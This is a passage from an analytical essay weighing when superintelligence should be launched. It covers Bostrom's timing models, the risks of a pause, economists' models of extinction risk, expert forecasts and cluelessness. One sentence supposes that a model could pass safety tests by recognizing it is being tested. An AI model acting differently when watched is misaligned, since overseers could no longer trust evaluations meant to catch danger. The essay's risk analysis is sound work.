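The medical breakthrough wouldn't have to come first. If people were confident that in five years the death rate from aging would drop by 90%, they could wait 50 years for about the same risk of death as they now face in less than ten. The simple rule for p* can fail here, because launching now might be better than waiting one more year but worse than waiting 50.

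A critic in the comments on Bostrom's paper objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but treats falling mortality as a side case, although he says it could push the launch date back considerably. When another reader replied that Bostrom does cover the possibility, the critic answered that he covers only its consequences and in effect gives it a probability of zero in the main tables.

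The critic is right that the probability is missing, and Bostrom's reply did not supply one. He said that longevity research had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. In the paper, he argues that clinical trials would keep death rates from falling quickly, and that a sudden change around that time would more likely be for the worse. The slow progress of AI-designed drugs through trials supports him if the pause lasts only a year or two, but it is a much weaker reply to someone considering a wait of 20 years.

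### How a pause could go wrong

The models treat the launch date as something people can set. In practice, somebody would have to stop the work to delay it, and Bostrom lists 14 ways this could do harm. For example, a pause might come too early, so that people thought it had been pointless and refused to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret programs. An exemption for national security could shift AI development to the military, with less public oversight.

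A strictly enforced pause could also be dangerous. Governments might build a surveillance system that outlasted the emergency. If chips and algorithms kept improving while large AI projects stood idle, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in capability, which might be riskier than steady progress.

One reader objected that much of the list consists of reasons a pause might not succeed. In this reader's view, a real pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only by broad agreement. That would address the sudden jump, but stopping all this research is a much larger task than shutting down a few huge training runs. The objection also leaves Bostrom's worry about surveillance mostly unanswered, although the reader pointed out that governments already control nuclear materials without global totalitarianism.

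Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new government powers, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says the present leaders are only a few months ahead, and his models often favor a pause of 1.3 years, which would require rivals to cooperate. He suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers were idle. This would be the kind of international agreement whose dangers he has just listed, though more limited than a ban.

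He doesn't claim that his models support any particular policy, but they give some support to his preference for a late pause over an early one, provided that safety work speeds up once the system exists.

### Counting the survival of humanity instead

Bostrom summarizes a simpler model that Binder published in 2021. It considers the survival of humanity instead of individual lifespans, so ordinary deaths don't count as a cost of waiting. The only cost is the chance that a war, a plague or something else wipes everyone out first. If that chance is b per year, and superintelligence would remove it, the best time to launch is when the catastrophe risk has fallen to

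p* = b / (b + r).

This is the formula from Bostrom's basic model with m₀ replaced by b and m₁ set to zero. If b is 0.1% a year and the catastrophe risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch when the risk is just under 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model and about nine years with the corrected death rate.

A government might have more reason to hurry than humanity as a whole. If it saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would want to launch once the risk from launching fell to about 9%. Safety research that cut that risk from 12% to 8% could therefore prompt it to launch long before the risk was low enough for everyone else.

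### Economists on growth and longer lives

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers what risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He finds that the answer depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. In Jones's model, people with these preferences would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for AI's effect on growth. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes the gain as a 50-fold rise in consumption. Growth of 10% a year would take about 40 years to produce that rise, and over that time a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds up to about a third. If the risk from AI were twice as high, the same people would do best never to run it.

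When γ is 2 or 3, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. With γ at 2, the first doubling of consumption provides half of all the benefit that further wealth could bring. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would double consumption in 35 years anyway, so faster growth is worth very little risk.

The result changes again if AI also helps people live longer. Even with γ at 3, Jones finds that people would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI would halve death rates. Rich people have little use for more possessions but still want more years to enjoy what they have. Extinction would also take away years of life, so the gain and the loss are of the same kind. This result is closer to Bostrom's, and both depend on the assumption that superintelligence would greatly reduce mortality.

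Bostrom's allowance for caution isn't directly comparable to these values, although his exponent of 0.74 corresponds to a much smaller γ of 0.26. Jones's γ measures how quickly people value extra consumption less as they get more of it, while Bostrom's measures the same decline for quality-adjusted years of life. Someone could care little about extra consumption and still care a great deal about living longer.

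Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to take these gambles than the average person because they tolerate more risk. In his model, a developer with a risk aversion (γ) of 1 and a public with a γ of 2 could agree on all the facts and still want opposite policies.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. The good outcome in their model is a fully automated economy that grows about as fast as computing hardware, historically 20–30% a year. At levels of risk aversion they consider realistic, a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop such AI at all unless the extinction risk could be reduced to zero. This result reverses only if the benefits of getting richer have no upper limit.

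In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's work to examine whether to pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the program, which had stopped at a local optimum, a pause better than slightly shorter or longer ones, without checking whether a very different length would be better still. With the error fixed, pausing was worthwhile in some additional cases. Models of this kind can easily have more than one local optimum, especially when safety progress speeds up or slows down abruptly.

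### Paying for safety instead of waiting for it

Bostrom assumes a rate of safety progress in all of his models. Spending more on safety might raise that rate, which would save lives without requiring anyone to die during a delay.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much it would be worth spending to lower the risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. His main case assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next decade, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Giving some weight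 to a future generation of the same size would raise the best yearly spending to 29.5% of output.

Jones has no measurements of how well safety spending works, so he also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of output. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit deaths from COVID, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

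If money could buy faster safety progress, the best launch date would change considerably. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50%, making the risk fall by 50% a year instead of 10% would shorten the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lower the chance of killing everyone at launch from 18.6% to 3.4%. Nobody knows what such fast progress would cost, or whether any amount of money could achieve it.

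## How far the answer moves when probabilities and dates change

The project that seemed to bring a singularity one day closer saved an expected 3,400 lives. That figure combined a 0.5 chance that the transition happens, a 0.8 chance that it goes well, a 0.5 chance that it soon ends most deaths, and a counterfactual share of 0.1. A pessimist could reasonably use 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 instead:

170,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 8.5 lives.

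This is 400 times smaller, although no input fell by more than a factor of ten. An optimist who chose 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would get about 55,000 lives. The two differ most on the counterfactual share, by a factor of 50.

Saving even 8.5 lives would be an excellent result for most projects. But the formula can only give positive answers, because it leaves out the possibility of catastrophe. With 8.2 billion people alive, an act that adds about 4 in 10 million to the chance that everyone dies cancels an expected gain of 3,400 lives. An added risk of about one in a billion cancels the pessimist's gain of 8.5 lives.

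| Added risk of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Net lives if the act saves 3,400 | Net lives if it saves 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +3,400 | +8.5 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8.2 | +3,392 | about 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | +2,580 | −812 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | −4,800 | −8,192 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | −78,600 | −81,992 |

Nobody can measure risks this small directly. Fortunately, some of the uncertainty cancels if the act does harm only by bringing the singularity forward. An act that moves the date a tenth as far then does a tenth as much good and a tenth as much harm, so the counterfactual share has no effect on the sign. Neither does the chance that the transition happens at all. Hastening is good on balance if each day of it adds less risk than

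170,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 8.2 billion ≈ 8 in a million,

or about 0.3 percentage points for a full year. With the pessimist's inputs, the limit is about 0.04 points a year. The earlier figure of 0.75 points assumed that a successful launch was certain to end nearly all deaths.

### Why the arrival date matters

Hastening the singularity by one day prevents about as many deaths whether it would otherwise arrive in 2035 or 2085. The arrival date still matters, partly because it affects how much a given effort can hasten the singularity.

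Suppose that building superintelligence takes a fixed amount of work, and that 100,000 people are working on it at the end. One extra person-year of useful work at any earlier time brings the finish forward by 1/100,000 of a year, or about five minutes, in which some 620 people die. If the singularity comes later and the field has grown to a million people by then, the same person-year saves 32 seconds and 62 lives. A lasting improvement, by contrast, saves more time the longer the work takes. A tool that makes all AI research 0.01% faster saves about four hours if the work takes five more years, and 35 hours if it takes 40.

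A later date also leaves more time for a war or a medical breakthrough to intervene. If the chance of such an event is 1% a year, a day saved in 2035 keeps about 91% of its value and a day saved in 2085 keeps 55%.

Recent forecasts suggest that ordinary medicine won't greatly extend lives before AI could, but they also cast doubt on how much AI would extend them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the panel's views from June and July 2026. Life expectancy in the United States is now 79. The median expert expects it to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 95 if AI progresses rapidly.

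In a population of constant size, raising life expectancy from 79 to 95 reduces annual deaths by only about 17%. The forecast is a median, so it allows a minority chance of far longer lives, and a superintelligence might go well beyond the AI in the panel's rapid scenario. Still, the forecast suggests that a 0.5 chance of the transition soon ending most deaths is on the high side. The panel was more hopeful about tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress, a difference of about 3,000 a day. Many forecasters blamed poverty and weak health systems for most of these deaths, so they doubted that new treatments would be the main reason for a decline.

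The launch date also affects how many lives are lost when hastening removes a day of safety work. Suppose that the catastrophe risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. If the launch is a year away, the risk at launch will be 18%. Hastening it by a day then loses about 430,000 expected lives through the missed safety work and saves at most 139,000. If the launch is 20 years away, the risk will have fallen to 2.4%, and hastening by a day loses about 58,000 expected lives and saves up to 166,000. Hastening is therefore harmful in the first case but beneficial in the second. This assumes that safety improves steadily over time. If researchers can only make progress by studying nearly finished systems, as Bostrom partly believes, a long wait before such systems exist reduces the risk less.

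### Multiplying averages

The product formula can also give a wrong answer when its inputs depend on one another. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the first, companies are careful and hard to hurry, so a project moves the date by only one day, but the singularity has a 0.9 chance of going well. In the second, companies are racing, so the project moves the date by ten days, but the singularity has only a 0.1 chance of going well.

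| | Chance of success | Days gained | Expected good days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful world | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Racing world | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| True average | | | 0.95 |
| Product of the averages | 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.75 |

Someone who multiplies the averages will expect to save about 470,000 lives, when the right answer is 160,000. In general, for two uncertain quantities X and Y,

average of X × Y = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

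The covariance, which measures how far the chance of success and the shift in the date move together, is −1.8 here. One way to avoid the mistake of multiplying their averages is to ask how many days the project moves the date *if things go well*. Nine out of ten good results come from the careful world, so the answer is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 days. Multiplying this by the overall 0.5 chance of success gives 0.95 days.

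The error can also go in the other direction. Suppose the chance of a good outcome and the chance of a cure for aging are both 0.9 in one world and both 0.1 in another, and the two worlds are equally likely. Multiplying the average chances gives 0.25, but the true chance of getting both is 0.41.

Some evidence suggests that faster AI progress goes with greater danger, a pattern that makes hastening look better than it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. These forecasts describe two different worlds, and the one with rapid progress may also be more dangerous for other reasons, so they don't show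 how much risk a single year of hastening would add.

The panel's two surveys also allow a rough comparison of benefits and harms. An additional 8-percentage-point risk of catastrophe would reduce the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left by about four months if the catastrophe killed just over a tenth of humanity, and by just over three years if it killed everyone. The benefit is the ten-year gap in American life expectancy, although that gap applies to 2100 and most people alive now would gain much less. On these medians, the gains and losses are roughly similar, which is far from what either camp claims.

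### When experts expect it

The panel gave its dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

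The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would move the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s.

The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. It also forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed. In an earlier round, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping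 to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Epoch AI's survey analysis, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later, so it gives little reason to favor either group's dates. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away.

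Some of the spread in forecasts comes from how the questions are phrased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. The median differed by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labor, though the two sound like nearly the same event. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, so some uncertainty would remain even if the experts agreed.

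The singularity's date has a modest effect on the simple count of lives. If there is a 1% chance each year that something else intervenes, moving the singularity from 2039 to 2065 lowers the value of hastening it by a day by less than a quarter. The date matters more for its effect on safety.

### How likely they think catastrophe is

Estimates of catastrophe risk vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–25% for Amodei to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, at 20%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A month later, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm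 Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Such numbers are hard to compare because people have different events and periods in mind. Permanently losing control of AI needn't kill anyone straight away, and many people give no time limit. Time limits can also change when others repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that Hubinger's figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it, then restates his "within the next decade" as "by 2030".

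The probability estimate also depends on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject averaged 50.5% on a similar question before it began. People who go to such events are presumably more worried than most. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* made the same point about surveys of leaders in AI safety, arguing that few would have chosen that work if they thought the danger was small.

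Probability estimates can depend heavily on the format of the question. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 changed by a factor of 750,000 depending on whether people answered with a percentage or in the form "1 in X".

The table puts some of these estimates into the 3,400-life example, keeping the other factors the same. The results are upper limits, because a singularity that avoids catastrophe might still not go well.

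| Estimate | Catastrophe risk | Most lives the project could save |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's median expert, slow progress | 2% | 4,165 |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | 4,038 |
| Panel's median expert, rapid progress | 10% | 3,825 |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2% | 3,562 |
| Irving | 50% | 2,125 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 4 |

The gain only halves as the risk rises from 2% to 50%, a range that covers most of the estimates people have given. Disagreement about the level of risk therefore has little effect on the benefits of hastening, but much more on the harm. If the risk is 5% and safety work reduces it by a hundredth each year, a year of hastening adds 0.05 percentage points. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, a year of hastening adds 5 points. The break-even figure of 0.3 points lies between these two. The argument requires an estimate of how much risk a year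 of hastening would add, but the surveys mostly collect estimates of how large the risk is.

### If the calculation itself is wrong

Suppose that a company's experts conclude that a project adds only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. That looks safely below the break-even risk of 4 in 10 million. But as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, such a figure is really the chance of catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

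P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

In their example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the experts' figure and comes almost entirely from the possible flaw. At that risk, the project in expectation causes about 8,200 deaths and saves 3,400 lives.

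A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even though lives depend on the arithmetic, hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

"Probing the Improbable" recommends checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model an 80% chance given that theory, and the calculations a 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument has a 68% chance of being sound. The work on launch dates contains mistakes and gaps at each level. Houlden's program stopped at the wrong optimum, a calculation error. Bostrom's model has the weakness of assuming a constant death rate. At the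 level of theory, Bostrom deliberately leaves out digital minds, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation, although he considers them relevant and important.

If the argument behind a moderate risk estimate is flawed, the true risk could just as easily be lower as higher, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error hardly changes a 10% risk anyway. But almost any correction to an estimate of one in a billion will be upward. For the same reason, allowing for error lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of doom but has a 30% chance of being flawed. If the risk is 20% when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is about 75%.

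A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only one time in a million, and the overall risk in the example would drop to about two in a billion. Independence may be hard to achieve for AI. Ten different tests of a model are much weaker evidence than ten independent arguments if the model could pass them all by recognizing that it is being tested.

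### Cluelessness

Some inputs may be so uncertain that even a rough estimate seems arbitrary. *Cluelessness*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, begins with a case where the uncertainty is harmless. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds and so changes which children they later conceive, and one of those children might become a murderous dictator. But refusing to help could produce a dictator in the same way. You have no reason to think either is more likely, so these possibilities cancel out in expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

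Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect an act's distant effects to be good, different reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. Hilary Greaves's example is giving out bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population or lead parents to have fewer children, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good.

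Hastening a singularity might protect people sooner from wars and plagues, but it would leave less time for safety work. Helping a careful company go faster might keep it ahead of reckless ones, or it might provoke them to speed up. These considerations are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks the future could be so large that a change in extinction risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might outweigh the lives a charity saves directly. Nobody can say whether bed nets raise or lower the risk by that much. He concludes that someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, including future people, may not have to prefer bed nets to a charity that spends about $7,500 on each treat for a sick child. This conclusion depends on our probabilities being widely spread,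 which he admits he can't prove and supports largely by intuition.

On the person-affecting view, cluelessness is less severe, because effects on people who would be born centuries from now mostly don't count. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, argues that cluelessness is manageable for attempts to do good in the near term, but that attempts to shape the distant future are inherently prone to backfire. Hastening is meant to help people alive today, but through an enormous disruption, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group. The distinction therefore supports hastening less than it supports a bed-net charity.

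Greaves herself isn't sure that complex cluelessness is a serious problem. People face the same mixture of conflicting reasons when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most simply use their judgment. A government deciding whether to go to war faces the same mixture. It would be strange to say that no option in these decisions could be better supported than the others.

### When the range includes the break-even point

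When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, one response is to use a range or set of probabilities, called imprecise probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one third, but you know only that the chance of drawing black is between zero and two thirds.

Now suppose that the most anyone can say about the 3,400-life project is that it adds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million to the risk of catastrophe. The project's net effect is then somewhere between saving 3,318 lives and losing 4,800. Two decision rules that Mogensen discusses give different advice:

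- **Maximality:** prefer an act only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. Hastening wins at the low end of the range and loses at the high end, so either choice is permissible.
- **Gamma-maxmin:** choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Hastening could lose 4,800 lives and doing nothing scores zero, so it is better to do nothing.

Both rules would favor the project if the whole range were below 4 in 10 million and reject it if the whole range were above that.

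Under maximality, the verdict can stay the same when the estimates change. If the project saved 4,400 lives instead of 3,400, the range would run from saving 4,318 lives to losing 3,800, and there would still be no preference. Anthony DiGiovanni defends this feature in *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay that uses an AI pause as its main example. He argues that someone who has no idea whether a pause would raise or lower the risk shouldn't start supporting it just because 6,000 more people have signed an open letter in its favor. When maximality allows both options, he suggests choosing on other moral grounds. For hastening, a principle against endangering people without their consent could then settle the matter.

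The philosopher Adam Elga also noticed an awkward result of the rule. Suppose you think the chance of some event is anywhere from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does, and another has the opposite terms. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but maximality allows you to refuse each in turn and gain nothing.

Mogensen considers gamma-maxmin too pessimistic. It also gives clear advice here only because doing nothing scored zero. In reality people might die in a catastrophe without the project too, and nobody knows how many. Suppose that there are two possibilities:

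| | Expected deaths without the project | Expected deaths with it |
|---|---|---|
| War is likely, and hastening adds little risk | 500,000,000 | 499,996,682 |
| War is unlikely, and hastening adds more risk | 400,000,000 | 400,004,800 |

The worst case is 500 million deaths without the project and 3,318 fewer with it, so gamma-maxmin now recommends hastening. A rule that sounds like simple caution can therefore favor speed or restraint, depending on what people fear would happen without the project.

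### The case for a single best guess

Greaves thinks a simpler reply may turn out to be right. On this view, a rational person settles on one probability for each possibility, by whatever means, and then chooses the act with the highest expected value. The person may find this choice uncomfortable but has nothing else to decide.

For the 3,400-life project, however, averaging the range doesn't settle on one best guess. If every added risk between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million is equally likely, the average is about 5 in 10 million, and the project loses an expected 741 lives. If the risk is instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be in the lower factor of ten as in the upper one, the average is about 2 in 10 million, and the project saves an expected 1,637. Both are natural ways to express ignorance. Greaves describes the general problem that when you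 treat possibilities as equally likely, the answer depends on how you divide them up.

Defenders of best guesses can point to forecasting. In December 2017 an amateur forecaster gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro by the end of 2018. He knew very little about the politics of the 27 countries involved, but his guess was good, and such quick guesses beat chance on average. Someone who would say only "between 1% and 60%" would have turned down some very good bets. *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that success in geopolitics doesn't settle how precise we should be about unfamiliar subjects. That seems right for superintelligence, because forecasters can look up how often countries hold referendums but have no record of past singularities.

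Imprecise probabilities can also make it too hard to learn. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias and allow any chance of heads from 0 to 1. However many times you toss the coin, almost any conclusion remains possible, because some starting belief is strong enough to outweigh the tosses. The range therefore never narrows, whereas someone who started with a single probability distribution over the possible biases would soon have a good idea of the bias.

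Some parts of a range are more plausible than others. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that the edges of the plausible range are vague, so maximality can't be the only test of whether one act is better supported than another. If nearly all the reasonable estimates favored a project, it would be odd to let a single extreme estimate veto it. DiGiovanni accepts that the edges are vague and that choosing them is partly arbitrary, but he thinks a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

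The most practical argument for using uncertain estimates is that people have to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large trials to give them a precise probability either. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed estimates from experts. This answers part of Shendruk's complaint, since people still have to decide even if they refuse to use a number without good data.

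A best guess also helps in deciding what to investigate. Better evidence about the counterfactual share would show whether the project saves 34 lives or 3,400, but if the harm comes only from haste, it can't show whether the project is a good idea. Better evidence about how much risk a year of hastening adds could help settle that. DiGiovanni warns that such research may achieve little if other, unanswerable questions leave it unclear whether the project does more good than harm, which is possible on the impersonal view. The person-affecting view raises fewer of those questions, so research seems more likely to help.

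## Lives per dollar, and how to discount an unverified estimate

In 2009 Anna Salamon estimated that $100 of funding for work on AI would save about 800 lives, or eight per dollar. She was counting lives saved by making a catastrophe less likely, so her figure supports safety work but not hastening the singularity. Estimating how many lives a dollar spent on hastening would save also requires multiplying unverified guesses, then deciding how far to trust the answer. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that such estimates need a much larger discount than people usually give them.

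### Eight lives per dollar

Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit from Yudkowsky's plan to build a self-improving AI as soon as possible. By 2009 it was raising money to make such an AI safe. She presented her estimate in New York that October, in the last talk of the institute's annual conference, which Ross (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, lists as *How much it matters to know what matters*. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) noted two of her inputs: a 7% risk from AI, apparently meaning the end of the world, and about 7 billion lives. Together they give

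0.07 × 7 billion = 490 million expected deaths.

The reporter didn't record the remaining steps, complaining that she breezed through them, but we can work backwards from her answer. If $100 saves 800 people out of 7 billion, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in nine million. At that rate, $61 million would remove the entire 7% risk. Later dollars would presumably achieve less than the first ones, so the figure of 800 lives per $100 could only have applied to a fairly small amount of money.

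A commenter who discussed an appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) transcribed the speaker's words as "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." She had just given the same figure for half a day of someone's time. People later disagreed about whose funding she meant. One defender said she was estimating the value of a good singularity in general, and that the institute worked on only one way of reaching it. According to The New Atlantis, however, she concluded that people should fund AI research and the institute.

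Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and guesses. She added that she had discussed it with many people and the bargain seemed robust, even if a slower transition might make it ten times worse. Some years later she took back the second remark. By then the issue seemed more complicated to her, and her estimate was lower, though still high.

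People discussed the figure again during the institute's 2011 appeal, in which donors offered to match gifts up to $125,000. One reader thought that any rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. Another, Peter Wildeford, called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" but said he would give his money to the institute if it was true. In a related exchange, a critic guessed that even unlimited funding could lower the risk of extinction by only about one percentage point. At Salamon's rate, that reduction would cost less than $9 million. A defender replied to the critic that estimates are the best we have, and that small efforts sometimes have disproportionate effects.

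Other calculations gave very different results. One writer assumed a 1% risk of extinction from AI over a century, and that spending $10 million a year would cut that risk by a tenth. That comes to $1 billion for 7 million lives, or about $143 each, compared with 12.5 cents in Salamon's estimate. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, which her talk inspired, put a 20% chance on intelligence being a clean concept that leads to fast progress and a 60% chance on it being slow and messy. It suggested that money for the institute would help in the first case but could do harm in the second, by discouraging work on messier systems, and that the net effect might even be slightly negative.

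### Karnofsky's argument for a larger discount

In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he still didn't think the institute was a good place to give. He explained the general reason in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

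Taking an estimate at face value ignores what we already knew, even if the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord gave the example of someone who scores 150 on an IQ test. The average is 100, so part of the high score is probably luck, and we should expect a lower score on a second test.

Karnofsky's example is a beer-ranking website that gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average rating, 3.66 out of 5. These matter less as real reviews accumulate, so a beer with a single five-star review gets only 3.78, while one with 100 five-star reviews gets 4.88.

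A Bayesian adjustment does the same for an estimate of how much good something does. A prior is what you believed before you saw the estimate. Suppose that your prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the estimate is x, with errors that have a standard deviation of e. Your adjusted belief is then also a bell curve, with

mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

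variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/e²),

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The new mean lies between the prior and the estimate, and closer to whichever is less spread out. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for GiveWell long before he ran an AI company, later warned that it was hard to use for precise calculations.

Karnofsky drew a surprising conclusion from this formula. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that someone claims a benefit of X but could easily be wrong by as much as X. The adjusted benefit is

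X / (X² + 1).

This is 0.5 if X is 1, about 0.1 if X is 10, and 0.001 if X is 1,000. A larger claim therefore counts for less if the error grows in proportion to the claim, which seems reasonable when nobody has any evidence for the claim.

People often make a simpler adjustment by multiplying the estimate by a small probability that it is right. Even allowing a 99.99% chance that Salamon's figure is worthless still leaves an estimate of one life per $1,250. Karnofsky thinks such adjustments can be far too small, and he cited *Probing the Improbable* as an example of the approach. Ord, who co-wrote the paper, replied that its method was consistent with Bayesian probability. He thought a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale, was the wrong shape for cases like these.

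### Salamon's estimate after adjustment

The number of lives saved per dollar varies so much between charities that it makes more sense to apply the formula to its logarithm. On this scale, a spread of one order of magnitude means about two thirds of projects are within a factor of ten of the median.

Suppose that your prior median is one life per $5,000, with a spread of one order of magnitude. This is generous to an unproven research project, since even the best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life. Give Salamon's estimate a spread of two orders of magnitude, so that an error by a factor of 100 would be unremarkable. In base-10 logarithms, the prior is −3.70 and the estimate is 0.90. The estimate has four times the variance, so it gets a quarter of the weight of the prior:

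0.8 × (−3.70) + 0.2 × 0.90 = −2.78.

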